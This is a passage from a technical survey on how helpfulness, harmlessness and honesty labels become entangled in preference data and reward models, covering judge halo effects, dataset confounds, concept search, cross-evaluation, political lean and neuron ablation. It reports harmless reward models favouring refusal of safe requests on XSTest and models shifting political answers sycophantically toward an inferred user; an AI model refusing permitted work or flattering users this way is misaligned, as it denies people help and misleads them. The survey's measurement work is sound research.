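$$\frac{0.50 + 0.15}{0.50+0.15+0.35} = 0.65$$

After subtracting quality, only the judge's impression is shared:

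$$\frac{0.15}{0.15 + 0.35} = 0.30$$

The subtraction can make the halo estimate too low or too high. If a fancy vocabulary impresses every judge, the statistical model includes that effect in essay quality, and the estimate is too low. Language models tend to share errors. In Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, four AI judges scoring a sample of HelpSteer2 responses agreed with one another at an average weighted kappa of 0.66, but with the human labels at only 0.31. The estimate is too high when quality has more than one dimension. If organization and argument improve together but grammar doesn't, a single quality number can't represent that, and the residuals correlate without any halo effect.

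Sunkavalli considers it unresolved whether language models have more halo than people. The judges appeared to have more in a first comparison, but the human raters in it had scored different essays on different criteria. The result did not hold when judges and humans scored the same traits of the same English essays. No judge then exceeded the more halo-prone of the two human raters on either of two essay sets. The estimates also depend on the statistical model. The human raters' residual halo was between 0.00 and 0.26 when they were modeled alone, but between 0.36 and 0.59 when they were modeled together with the judges.

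The 0.264 therefore suggests that halo exists in essay scoring by language models, but it is not a sound estimate of halo in honesty or harmlessness labels.

The remedy, rating one criterion at a time, is easier to apply. It is long-standing advice for human raters, and Rao and Callison-Burch follow it with their language-model judges. When Sunkavalli had six of the cheaper judges score each competency in a separate request, the median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, with decreases for five of the six. A developer who labels with a language model can run the same comparison on a few hundred responses. If the correlation between honesty and helpfulness drops when the model scores them separately, the difference came from the labeling procedure.

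### When each objective has its own dataset

With separate datasets, there is no table of correlations to compute, and the mixing of objective with dataset described earlier is hard to undo. Kashyap, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Too Helpful, Too Harmless, Too Honest or Just Right?*, train one expert module per objective and then combine the modules. The training data differ in almost every respect:

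| Objective | Dataset | Contents | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Alpaca | Instructions with answers written by a GPT-3.5 model | 20,000 |
| Harmlessness | BeaverTails | Questions about harmful topics with safe answers | 27,186 |
| Honesty | TruthfulQA | 817 questions with correct and incorrect answers | 5,678, after rearranging answers |

If the honesty module writes shorter answers than the helpfulness module, honesty training may cause brevity, or TruthfulQA may just have short answers. In a regression, the variable for the objective would be identical to the variable for the dataset, so no statistical adjustment can separate their effects, and neither can more examples from the same three datasets.

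The problem is worse if the experts can recognize a dataset by its vocabulary. In this system, their inputs are 500 numbers based on word frequencies, with more weight on words that are rare across the texts. Words like "poison" or "steal" could identify a BeaverTails question, and an expert could then specialize in that topic.

In their 2026 paper on the same datasets, Kashyap and colleagues add a different system prompt for each objective. They plot the models' internal features and interpret overlap between the three groups of points as interference between objectives. But texts on different topics, in different formats and with different system prompts would form separate groups in most language models, and two datasets with similar formats might overlap. Plotting the base model's features in the same way would be a useful control, because groups that are already separate before alignment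 training can't be a product of it.

The fix is to break the one-to-one match between objective and dataset. Raters could judge the honesty of some Alpaca and BeaverTails answers, or the developer could find a second dataset for each objective. If honesty training shortens answers with each of two very different datasets, the shortening is less likely to come from the format of one of them.

### Predicting the source from surface features

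A small classifier, such as logistic regression, can show how easy the datasets are to tell apart. An auditor takes an equal number of texts from each source and reduces each text to features that carry little information about its meaning, such as word count, line breaks, question marks and list markers. The auditor then trains the classifier to predict the source from these features and tests it on texts left out of training. With three sources, guessing gives an accuracy of one third.

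A classifier could probably identify which preference dataset many responses came from by their length alone. Cui and colleagues report that responses average 37 tokens in OpenAI's summarization data, 95 in the helpful part of HH-RLHF and 305 in UltraFeedback.

Kashyap and colleagues turn TruthfulQA's 817 questions into thousands of examples by rearranging the answers. If versions of one question end up in both the training and test sets, the classifier can score well by recognizing the question, so all versions should go in the same set.

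High accuracy means a model *could* tell the objectives apart without learning anything about honesty or harm. Low accuracy is weaker evidence, because it rules out only the features the auditor included.

For preference pairs, a better version uses the difference between the two responses, because anything that depends only on the prompt cancels out, as it does in the Bradley-Terry loss. The auditor trains a classifier to predict the honesty winner from differences in length and formatting, then tests it on helpfulness labels. If the order of responses is randomized, accuracy above 50% would mean that the surface features associated with winning on honesty also tend to go with winning on helpfulness, while accuracy clearly below 50% would mean that they tend to go with losing. A truthfulness study in the next section uses short word sequences as a similar control.

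Surface features predict public labels to some extent. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) reports that rules that did not assess the quality being judged reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets. Those labels may still be correct, since a surface feature such as length can be legitimate evidence.

Counting words and line breaks doesn't capture tone. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) covers 40 personality traits. For each trait, an annotator decides which response in a pair shows it more, or that it isn't relevant. The annotations show which traits go together, such as an avoidant tone and refusal, and which oppose each other, such as conciseness and verbosity. The paper also reports how often both traits were relevant, because agreement on only a handful of response pairs is weak evidence of a correlation.

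An auditor can use the same annotations to identify shared features. For each trait, the auditor can multiply its correlation with the honesty label by its correlation with the helpfulness label, as in the earlier example with length, to estimate how much of the correlation between the labels that trait could explain.

### Searching for concepts that occur together

Somebody still had to think of the forty traits. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) searches a much longer list that no person wrote. The list comes from a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites a language model's internal activity as many features, only a few of which are active at a time. People can often interpret these features; one might be active mainly on mentions of dogs.

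Jiang and colleagues feed each text to Llama 3.3 70B and use an existing sparse autoencoder to record which features become active. A language model names a feature by comparing ten phrases that activate it with ten that don't, which gives 61,521 labeled concepts. A text counts as containing a concept if the corresponding feature is active on at least one token. The texts can come from any person or model, because Llama doesn't have to generate them.

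The next step is to find concepts that occur together more often than chance predicts. The measure is *normalized pointwise mutual information* (NPMI):

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\ln\dfrac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}}{-\ln P(i,j)}$$

P(i) and P(j) are the shares of texts that contain concept i and concept j, and P(i, j) is the share that contain both. The result is 0 if the concepts are independent, 1 if they always occur together and −1 if they never do.

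Suppose 10% of texts contain legal warnings, 5% mention medication and 4% contain both. If the two were independent, 0.5% would contain both, so they occur together eight times as often as expected. Dividing ln 8 (2.08) by −ln 0.04 (3.22) gives an NPMI of 0.65. Of the texts that mention medication, 80% also contain a legal warning.

Most high NPMI values are uninteresting. For example, "dog" and "pet" occur together because they are related in meaning. Jiang and colleagues therefore compare the concepts' labels using a text-similarity score and keep only pairs with a high NPMI (above 0.6 for real datasets) and a low similarity (below 0.2). They also remove pairs that are mostly active on the same or neighboring tokens, which are often one concept under two names.

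Normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI) favors rare concepts, and with about 1.9 billion possible pairs of concepts, some will score high by chance. If two unrelated concepts each occur in only one text in a dataset of 1,000, there is a one-in-1,000 chance that it is the same text, which would give them the maximum NPMI of 1. An auditor should therefore require a minimum number of texts for each concept.

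Long texts are also more likely to contain any given concept, so length can make unrelated concepts occur together. This effect is usually small. If two concepts each occur in 2% of short texts and 18% of long ones, and there are equally many short and long texts, length alone produces an NPMI of 0.12.

### Planted and real correlations

Jiang and colleagues tested the method by adding 10 texts with an unusual combination of properties to 990 ordinary texts from the Pile, a large collection used to train language models. The combinations included Croatian with many emojis, baseball rules with slang, and conservative economic opinions in an academic tone. The method recovered them. A language model that read the texts and listed correlations found them only some of the time, and its answers changed with the order of the texts.

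They repeated the test with 10,000 texts. The search again recovered the planted combinations. For comparison, they gave the language model the texts in ten batches of 1,000 and asked for up to ten correlations per batch. This is how many of the ten batches led it to each planted combination:

| Planted combination | 0.2% of texts | 0.5% of texts | 1% of texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian and emojis | 0 | 2 | 1 |
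| Baseball and slang | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Economics and academic tone | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Economics and conservative opinions | 1 | 3 | 6 |

The comparison somewhat favors the concept search. The language model had to name a planted combination in at most ten answers, while the search only had to include a relevant pair in a longer list of candidates. The standard for relevance was also loose. For the Croatian texts, a pair of features labeled "Russian" and "emoji" would count. Someone who didn't know what to look for would still have to read through the list.

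On 5,000 internet comments from the CivilComments dataset, the search found that features for offensive language occurred together with features for race, gender and religion. A language model checked the comments and confirmed most of these links. If raters label such comments for harm, words that refer to a group may predict the harm label even in polite comments. A model trained on the labels could then treat any mention of the group as harmful, and harmlessness training would change how fairly it handles questions about that group. The search measured only which concepts occur together, so these effects on labels and training are still hypotheses.

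In 5,000 texts from the Pile, the search linked question-and-answer formats with software, and biographies with category labels. The first pair came from Stack Exchange pages and the second from Wikipedia. The method can therefore detect the confounding of content and source described above without any input indicating that the texts come from several sources.

The basic search uses no preference labels. Jiang and colleagues also compare datasets by the difference in how often each concept occurs. An auditor could compare the winning and losing responses for honesty this way, do the same for helpfulness, and look for concepts that are more common among the winners in both.

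### Missing concepts

The autoencoder that Jiang and colleagues used has 65,536 features, but about 4,000 of them have no labels. They suggest this may be because Goodfire, the company that made the autoencoder, removed many harmful features, which an audit of harmlessness labels would need. The tool also limited texts to 2,048 tokens, so an audit would miss the ends of long conversations.

Some properties are hard to find with any list of concepts. For example, whether a response agrees with a user's mistaken belief depends on the prompt, the response and the facts, so an auditor who searches only the responses will see polite, confident text and may miss the agreement.

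### From the data to the trained model

An audit can't determine whether a model will use a correlation that the audit finds, as the diverging training runs of Soubki and colleagues showed. Finding out requires examining a trained model.

Jiang and colleagues did this for Tulu-3, an open model with public training data. In 10,000 training examples, they found that math, lists and mathematical formatting in the prompt were correlated with "hope" in the response. The texts explained this correlation, since many solutions to math problems contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". The model that generated the data had been instructed to include it.

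They then wrote new prompts that varied five possible triggers and read Tulu-3's answers. The model had learned the phrase, which a comparable Llama model never produced. Problems with several parts and a named character triggered it most, even though some were about coding instead of math, and single-part questions without a character triggered it less. The phrase was correlated with math in the data, but the model had also learned to associate it with the format of the problems.

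## Experiments that train on one objective and test on another

*Cross-evaluation* means training a model on one objective and testing it on another, and it is the direct way to find out whether correlated labels affect the model. Most researchers use reward models for this because these models take less compute to train than policies and their scores are easy to compare. The results form a matrix with a row for each training objective and a column for each test objective.

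Tanwar and Atanasova trained reward models on the helpful part of HH-RLHF, the harmless part, or both. Averaging their published accuracies over 17 helpfulness tests and 8 harmlessness tests gives this matrix:

| Training data | Helpfulness tests | Harmlessness tests |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 51.3% | 30.5% |
| Harmless | 43.9% | 70.8% |
| Both | 50.4% | 60.6% |

Guessing would score 50% on most of these tests, and less on the few that offer more than two responses. The matrix has no results for the helpful models without helpfulness training, so it doesn't show whether that training lowered their harmlessness score to 30.5%, although a score that low looks like strong entanglement.

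### Controls for the matrix

Write A_ij for the score on test j after training on objective i, and A_0j for the score without that training. The effect of the training is

$$E_{ij} = A_{ij} - A_{0j}$$

Entanglement appears in the cells where i and j differ.

The baseline A_0j needs some care for reward models because their scoring layer starts out random. One untrained model's scores are mostly noise, so a researcher would have to average over many random layers. Another option is to train on the same pairs with each winner chosen at random, which keeps the texts and the amount of training but removes the information in the labels. Swapping the winner and loser in every pair is a stronger check, because an effect of the labels should then reverse while an effect of the base model should stay the same.

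The choice of base model can affect how a reward model scores responses. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B on identical preference data with identical settings. The models then scored one-word answers to the question of what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama-based model ranked words about individual achievement higher than the Gemma-based model did, and words about relationships lower. During training on about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed early but persisted. With another dataset, the gap became small after roughly 100,000 pairs. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models rank text from their own base model's family somewhat higher than other reward models do, even after accounting for the source of the preference data. Reward models therefore have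 an advantage on tests where most of the better responses come from their base model's family.

Researchers also need several runs with different random seeds. Tanwar and Atanasova report that the harmless version of SmolLM2-360M averaged 35% on AlpacaEval Easy, with a standard deviation of 14 points across three seeds. More seeds don't make up for a small test. AlpacaEval Easy has 100 pairs, so random guessing has a standard error of 5 points, and another of their tests has only 28 pairs.

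Two extra rows help explain an effect. The first is a surface-feature classifier like those in the previous section, trained on the same labels. If it produces the same result on the other objective, the reward model may be using surface features too. The second is a model trained on both objectives together. Bai and colleagues found that preference models trained on a mixture of helpful and harmless data could learn both, even though models trained mainly on one scored below chance on the other. Larger models were also less sensitive to the proportions of the mixture. A very low score on the other objective therefore doesn't mean the two are incompatible.

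The tests should use pairs of responses that match in topic and length. Otherwise, a "harmlessness" test may partly measure a preference for short answers.

Even a well-matched test can give misleading results. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) used pairs of morally acceptable and unacceptable actions. INF-ORM-70B, a leading reward model, picked the acceptable action only 39.4% of the time when every pair came with the same fixed question, but 99.6% of the time when the prompt gave explicit instructions. A score below chance can therefore come from the wording of the test. Ghazaryan and Dönmez also found that leading reward models avoided stereotypes about race and religion but favored stereotypes about gender and profession. These tendencies canceled out in the overall bias score, which was close to zero, so a fairness column needs separate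 results for each group.

### Truthfulness training and political lean

In an early experiment of this kind, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues trained reward models on truthfulness alone and then measured their political lean (*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, 2024). Previous research had found that fine-tuning moved language models to the political left, but fine-tuning data usually mix helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness, so it was unclear which objective was responsible.

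They used four sources of true and false statements:

- TruthfulQA, whose questions are designed to draw out false answers
- FEVER, with claims about entities from Wikipedia
- SciQ, with science questions
- 4,000 simple facts and falsehoods that they generated with GPT-4 and Gemini

Each training pair had one true and one false response. The base models were the 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameter versions of Pythia, an open model family with public pretraining data. Fulay and colleagues trained each combination of model and dataset on five different splits of the data, for a total of 60 runs.

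For the test, the researchers had GPT-3.5 Turbo write TwinViews-13k, a set of 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topic. One pair contains a left-leaning prediction that clean energy will create jobs and a right-leaning objection that subsidies for it waste taxpayers' money. They asked the model for statements of similar style and length, and two of the researchers read random samples to check the political positions.

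The models gave left-leaning statements a higher average reward in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset. If the 12 results were independent coin flips, at least 11 would favor left-leaning statements about 0.3% of the time. They aren't independent, because all the models come from the Pythia family and were tested on the same TwinViews political statements, so a quirk of either could affect all 12.

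Larger models usually leaned further left, but differences in training may explain part of this. Fulay and colleagues updated every parameter of the smallest model, but trained only a small set of added parameters for the other two. They also tested three existing reward models trained on general preference data, and all three leaned left.

### Why the cause remained unknown

Fulay and colleagues searched the truthfulness data for political keywords, checked the matches by hand, and removed the political content they found before training the 12 combinations. That content would have been the simplest explanation for the lean, but it can't have caused it because it was removed. It made up about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the other datasets, and included 35 SciQ examples about climate change. The search could still have missed facts that have become political but don't contain any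 of the keywords.

A shared feature of style could also explain the left lean. If words like "not" are more common both in false statements and in right-leaning ones, a reward model could learn to penalize negation and appear to lean left. To test this, Fulay and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each dataset, using only sequences of up to three words, and had it score the political statements. The classifier trained on the generated facts had a lean similar to that of the reward models, so style is a likely explanation for that dataset. For the other three datasets, the classifier's lean showed no clear relationship to that of the reward models.

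That result doesn't rule out other shared features, because short word sequences capture tone poorly. In the clean energy pair, the left-leaning statement is a promise of a benefit and the right-leaning one is a complaint about a cost. If true statements in the training data tend to be more positive than false ones, a model that learned to reward a positive tone would favor the left-leaning statement in such pairs. An auditor could test this by having people or a model rate the tone of all the statements, or by rewriting the political pairs so that both statements are promises of a benefit.

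The political lean also varied by topic. In a regression for the truthfulness-trained models, left-leaning statements about labor unions scored 0.23 higher than right-leaning ones. The difference was only 0.07 for climate change, and right-leaning statements about the death penalty scored 0.15 higher than left-leaning ones. If the models had mainly learned scientific facts that support one side, the effect should be larger for climate change than for labor unions. Fulay and colleagues suggest that some topic differences may reflect what the models learned about politicized issues in pretraining.

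An inherited lean is plausible because the truthfulness datasets were small. The generated facts, for example, made only about 2,000 pairs, while Christian and colleagues needed about 100,000 to reduce the difference between two base models. However, Christian and colleagues measured different values, and the earlier research that prompted the experiment found base models to be more right-leaning than fine-tuned ones. If that holds for Pythia, inheritance alone would produce the opposite of the observed lean.

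Fulay and colleagues have no untrained baseline and no reward models trained on a different objective, so their experiment can't show whether truthfulness labels cause a stronger left lean than other labels would. Training on reversed labels would help identify the cause and take little compute, since they estimate that all their training took about 20 hours on one GPU. If models trained to reward falsehoods leaned right, the truth labels or something correlated with them would be responsible for the original left lean. If those models also leaned left, the likely source would be the base model or the political statements.

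### Related results since 2024

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication with newer base models. The closest studies measure political lean without training on truthfulness, and their results depend heavily on how they measure that lean.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven open reward models with the answers of 60 demographic groups to 493 American survey questions. The models best matched people from the South with less formal education, and matched groups with more extreme political views relatively poorly. One of the seven was UltraRM, which leaned left on TwinViews. Both findings can be true, because agreeing with a group across many survey questions is different from preferring one side of a pair of political statements. But they make it harder to describe reward models as simply left-leaning.

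For language models, the evidence of a left lean is broader. In *Large Means Left* (2025), Exler, Schutera and colleagues used a German voting-advice questionnaire and found that models, especially larger ones, agreed most with left-leaning parties. The effect of size resembles the trend in Pythia, but the result doesn't show that truthfulness training causes this pattern. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) analyzed 88,110 responses from 11 models and found that instruction-tuned models generally leaned further left, but measures of political bias were often unstable.

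A model's measured political lean also depends on who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that six models leaned left on three questionnaires. The models shifted to the right when the prompt presented the user as a conservative Republican, and those with the strongest initial left lean shifted most. A political column in a cross-evaluation matrix should therefore include several tests and several kinds of user, as should measurements of the political shifts under steering discussed in a later section.

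### Helpful, harmless and mixed reward models

Tanwar and Atanasova trained reward models on helpful data, harmless data, and a mix of the two. They used six base models, three sizes each of SmolLM2 and GPT-2, and trained each one on each kind of data with three seeds, producing 54 reward models. The largest has 1.7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

These are the average accuracies on six of the 25 tests. The last column is *retention*, a measure explained below.

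| Test | Helpful | Harmless | Mixed | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval Easy | 87% | 18% | 88% | 0.93 |
| LLMBar Neighbor | 23% | 74% | 21% | 0.24 |
| Refusals Dangerous | 0.2% | 96% | 42% | 0.43 |
| Refusals Offensive | 19% | 99% | 87% | 0.87 |
| XSTest, should refuse | 12% | 99% | 86% | 0.86 |
| XSTest, should respond | 91% | 6% | 64% | 0.68 |

AlpacaEval Easy compares answers from GPT-4 Turbo with answers from Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model. LLMBar Neighbor is an adversarial test in which the wrong answer fits a similar but different instruction. XSTest has dangerous requests that a model should refuse, and harmless ones that contain alarming words.

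Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that harmlessness training makes reward models more robust against responses that are only superficially helpful. In support of this, the harmless models scored 74% on LLMBar Neighbor and also outscored the helpful models on the other three adversarial LLMBar tests. But a model that was better at judging whether an answer follows the instruction should also usually prefer GPT-4 Turbo's answers to Alpaca 7B's. The harmless models chose the GPT-4 Turbo answer only 18% of the time, and they scored 44% on LLMBar Natural, which has ordinary comparisons.

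### Could one surface feature explain the results?

The harmless models tend to do worse on the tests where the helpful models do better. Across the 12 helpfulness tests from RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models, the two groups' average accuracies correlate at −0.94. A single surface feature would produce this pattern if one kind of training rewarded it and the other penalized it.

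Suppose the better response is also the more elaborate one in 85% of AlpacaEval Easy pairs but only 25% of LLMBar Neighbor pairs. A model that always favored the elaborate response would score 85% on the first set and 25% on the second, and one that always favored the plain response would score 15% and 75%. The helpful models actually scored 87% and 23%, and the harmless models 18% and 74%. Either kind of model could get these results without understanding the instruction.

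The training data make such a feature plausible. Crowdworkers who want help may choose detailed answers, while the less harmful response to a red-team prompt may often be a brief refusal. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) cites evidence that lists, links, bold text and emojis change reward models' preferences, and tests a method for reducing these biases. In three of four settings, language models trained with the corrected reward models gave more truthful answers, so format can affect an objective unrelated to it.

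This explanation is still an inference from average accuracies. The two objectives could also give opposite signs to a deeper property, such as willingness to do what the user asks, and produce the same mirror-image results. To decide whether a surface feature is responsible, a researcher could rewrite the responses in AlpacaEval Easy and LLMBar Neighbor so that both responses in each pair have the same length, format and polish, without changing which one is correct. If surface features explain the results, both kinds of model should move toward 50% on both tests. If harmlessness training gives real robustness, the harmless models should stay near 74% on LLMBar Neighbor. The researcher could also make the correct LLMBar answers more elaborate than the incorrect ones, in which case a preference for plain answers would push the harmless models below 50%.

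### What low retention means

Tanwar and Atanasova use retention to measure how much of the single-objective models' behavior survives in the mixed model. Let C_H, C_S and C_HS be the sets of test items that the helpful, harmless and mixed models get right. Then

$$\text{Retention} = \frac{|C_{HS} \cap (C_H \cup C_S)|}{|C_H \cup C_S|}$$

Of the items that at least one single-objective model gets right, retention is the fraction that the mixed model also gets right. It averaged 0.57 on the helpfulness tests and 0.62 on the harmlessness tests, which the researchers interpret as interference between the objectives.

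Retention can be low even when the mixed model keeps everything that one of the single-objective models learned. On 100 LLMBar Neighbor pairs, the helpful model gets 23 right and the harmless model gets 74 right. If they never get the same pair right, the denominator is 97, and a mixed model that makes exactly the same choices as the helpful model would have a retention of 23/97, or 0.24, which is also the reported figure. On AlpacaEval Easy, a mixed model that copied the helpful one would have a retention between 0.87 and 1, and the reported figure is 0.93.

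The real mixed models came within 8 points of the helpful models' accuracy on all 17 helpfulness tests, though they weren't exact copies. On LLMBar Neighbor, the accuracies imply that the mixed models agreed with the helpful models on at least 55% of pairs and with the harmless models on at most 47%. The low retention on that test mostly reflects this closer agreement with the helpful models. One reason may be that HH-RLHF has nearly three helpfulness comparisons for every harmlessness comparison. Training on equal numbers of each would test this.

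The mixed models performed more like the harmless models on most tests where refusing was correct, such as Refusals Offensive. On Refusals Dangerous they were in between, at 42%, so they lost much of the effect that harmlessness training alone would have had.

Joint training clearly improved results on XSTest. The harmless models favored refusal almost regardless of the request, and the helpful models nearly always favored an answer. Averaged over the two halves of the test, the harmless models scored 52% and the helpful models 51%, about the same as guessing, while the mixed models scored 75%. The mixed models had learned to tell dangerous requests from safe ones that only sound dangerous, which neither dataset taught on its own.

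On held-out HH-RLHF data, however, the mixed version of the smallest SmolLM2 model scored about 6 points lower than the two single-objective versions. The mixed version of the largest SmolLM2 model scored about 1 point lower, which fits Bai and colleagues' finding that mixed data hurts larger models less. But the GPT-2 models showed no such trend, and results from six small models can't show how much interference would remain in the much larger ones that developers use today.

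### Removing neurons

To find the source of the interference, Tanwar and Atanasova examined individual neurons, the units that make up a network's layers. Each neuron outputs a number, its activation, for a given text. For each objective, they labeled the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on that objective's data as specific to it. They then *ablated* these neurons (set their activations to zero) and repeated the tests.

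Ablating the neurons lowered the harmless models' accuracy by about 12 points on harmlessness tests and raised it slightly on helpfulness tests. The helpful models lost about 7 points on helpfulness tests and gained about 5 on harmlessness tests. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that the neurons support the objective the model was trained on and suppress the other one.

General damage to the model would look much the same, because a badly damaged reward model chooses at random and its accuracy moves toward 50% from above or below. For the largest SmolLM2 model, ablation reduced the helpful version's accuracy on its own held-out data from 74.5% to 50.4%, and the harmless version's from 73.8% to 52.3%. Averaged over all base models, the harmless models' accuracy fell from 99% to 71% on the XSTest requests that a model should refuse, and rose from 6% to 33%, still below chance, on those that it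 should answer.

GPT-2 medium is an exception that fits the paper's conclusion better. After ablation, its harmless version scored 71% on the requests it should answer, up from 6%, and only 39% on those it should refuse. Guessing can't explain a reversal past 50%, so the removed neurons do seem to have been suppressing a preference for answering in this model.

Ablating the selected neurons did more damage than ablating random ones. But highly active neurons may be important for processing almost any text. Ablating neurons that are highly active on unrelated text, such as news articles, would show how much of the effect is specific to helpfulness or harmlessness.

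### Neurons that both objectives use

Of the neurons selected in either the helpful or the harmless model, about 50% were selected in both. For random sets with the same distribution across layers, the overlap was 30%. The difference suggests some real sharing, but both models started from the same pretrained network. Neurons that were highly active before reward training probably stayed active in both models, which would create overlap even if the two objectives had nothing in common. The experiment lacks a comparison with the base model's most active neurons.

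Tanwar and Atanasova next ablated the shared neurons in the mixed models. Accuracy fell by 10.0 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 points on helpfulness tests. Ablating the neurons found only in the helpful set or only in the harmless set lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points. With sets of equal size and an overlap of 50%, there are twice as many shared neurons as neurons unique to each set, but ablating the shared neurons had more than five times the effect, so the number of neurons alone doesn't explain the difference.

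Shared neurons could contain information that is useful for both objectives, or the two objectives could compete for those neurons. To distinguish these possibilities, Tanwar and Atanasova used *activation patching*, which means running two models on the same text and copying activations from one into the other. They patched the shared neurons of the mixed models with activations from the helpful models and, separately, from the harmless models. They scored each test +1 if both patches changed accuracy in the same direction, −1 if they changed it in opposite directions, and 0 if neither had an effect.

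| Neurons patched | Harmlessness tests | Helpfulness tests |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | −0.50 | −0.04 |
| Random, same procedure | 0.38 | 0.09 |

On the harmlessness tests, the two patches usually had opposite effects, which supports the idea of competition. On the helpfulness tests, the score was close to zero, so the evidence for conflict comes almost entirely from eight tests, most of which are about whether to refuse or answer.

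The helpful and harmless models make opposite choices on those tests, so copying influential activations from each into a mixed model should move it in opposite directions. This would happen if the neurons represented two incompatible ideas, as Tanwar and Atanasova propose, but also if they represented a single property, such as compliance with the request, that one kind of training had increased and the other had decreased. Repeating the patching on pairs in which both responses comply, with length and format matched, would show whether any conflict remains when compliance is held constant.

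## Finding the responsible training examples

Cross-evaluation can show that training on helpfulness labels changed a model's honesty, but not which of the thousands of preference pairs caused the change. Researchers look for those pairs mainly with dataset cartography, which records how a model learns each pair during training, and influence functions, which estimate how the trained model would change if a pair were given more or less weight.

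### Dataset cartography

Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, developed the method for classification tasks, where every example has one correct label. After each pass through the training data, called an epoch, they recorded the probability that the model gave to the correct label. An example's *confidence* is the mean of these probabilities over E epochs, and its *variability* is their standard deviation:

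$$\mu_i = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_{i,e}, \qquad \sigma_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}(p_{i,e}-\mu_i)^2}$$

Plotting confidence against variability gives a map of the dataset. Examples with high confidence and low variability are *easy to learn*, those with low confidence and low variability are *hard to learn*, and those with high variability are *ambiguous*.

To test what each region contributes, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, on parts of WinoGrande, a set of commonsense puzzles. Training on the full data gave 79.7% accuracy on WinoGrande and 86.0% on a separate set of similar puzzles. The most ambiguous third of the data gave 78.7% and 87.6%, and the third with the highest confidence gave 69.4% and 83.9%. Training failed on small sets that contained only the most ambiguous examples, so the model still needed some easy ones. Many of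 the hard-to-learn examples had wrong labels.

For preference pairs, the correct label is the winning response, and the Bradley-Terry model gives its probability from the reward model's scores at the end of each epoch. Here are two pairs over three epochs:

| | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Confidence | Variability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| Pair B | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.21 |

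Pair A is easy. Pair B is ambiguous because the reward model scored the losing response higher after the first epoch, the winning one higher after the second, and the losing one higher again after the third.

A pair's confidence limits its variability. Probabilities with mean μ can't have a standard deviation above √(μ(1 − μ)), so a pair with a confidence of 0.95 has a variability of at most 0.22. Three epochs also give a noisy standard deviation, while many epochs may let a large reward model memorize its training pairs, which would make them all look easy. Recording the probabilities several times within an epoch would help. Averaging over several runs would also help, since the coordinates of WinoGrande examples correlated at 0.75 or a little higher between runs with different random seeds.

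### Alignment Data Map

In *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) make a similar-looking map for preference data, but the axes measure different things. They score every response to a prompt using a language-model judge, an existing reward model, or the response's similarity to a reference answer from GPT-4o. The vertical axis is the average score of the prompt's responses (quality), and the horizontal axis is the variance of those scores (variability). No training is involved, so a prompt's position doesn't reflect how a model learns from its responses.

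Lee and colleagues set aside the third of the prompts with the highest variability and split the rest by quality. They then trained language models on each part with two methods that learn directly from preference pairs, without a separate reward model: direct preference optimization (DPO) and a variant called SimPO. These are the win rates of LLaMA-3-8B on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, after training on UltraFeedback:

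| Training data | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|
| Random third | 13.47 | 4.90 |
| High variability | 8.59 | 4.23 |
| Low variability, low quality | 11.55 | 5.17 |
| Low variability, high quality | 17.73 | 25.24 |
| All data | 18.19 | 17.54 |

With SimPO, the high-quality third did much better than the full dataset. With DPO, it came close to the full dataset but did not beat it, and for a second model, Mistral-7B, it did slightly worse than a random third. The SimPO advantage also depends on the scoring method. It grew when a reward model supplied the scores (a result of 27.59) and disappeared when a language-model judge did (16.28).

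The map's second use is to find bad labels. For each prompt, Lee and colleagues compute the cosine similarity between the labels and the map's scores, and treat a low value as a warning. In one example, the prompt is a film trivia question with a request for a short answer. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 gave 2.75 to the response with only the correct name, "LaVern Baker", and 3.25 to a response that gave a wrong name and added an unrelated question. The similarity to the reference answer was 1.0 for the correct response and at most 0.22 for the others.

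This label looks wrong, but cosine similarity is a poor way to detect it. The four labels and four scores in the example have a cosine similarity of 0.67, and it would have been 0.68 if GPT-4 had given all four responses the same label. Since all the numbers are positive, the measure depends heavily on how uneven the scores are, so it flags prompts with one response that scores far above the rest, almost regardless of the labels. An ordinary correlation, which subtracts the averages first, is −0.17 here.

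The training results for label diagnosis are mixed too. Lee and colleagues trained LLaMA-3-8B on the 1% of prompts with the lowest similarity, once with the original labels and once with preferences derived from the scores. Under DPO, the new preferences raised the win rate on the MT-Bench conversation test from 25.6 to 28.8 but lowered the average rating from 4.55 to 4.47. Under SimPO, the new preferences lowered the win rate from 30.9 to 28.1.

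### Comparing the maps of two objectives

Maps based on training could help an auditor find pairs that teach a model the same shortcut for two objectives. The following procedure is a proposal:

1. Take pairs that have a label for each objective, such as those in PKU-SafeRLHF.
2. Train one reward model per objective, starting from the same base model and showing the pairs in the same order, and make a map for each.
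3. For each objective, train a surface-feature classifier like those described earlier, and record its predictions on pairs left out of its training.
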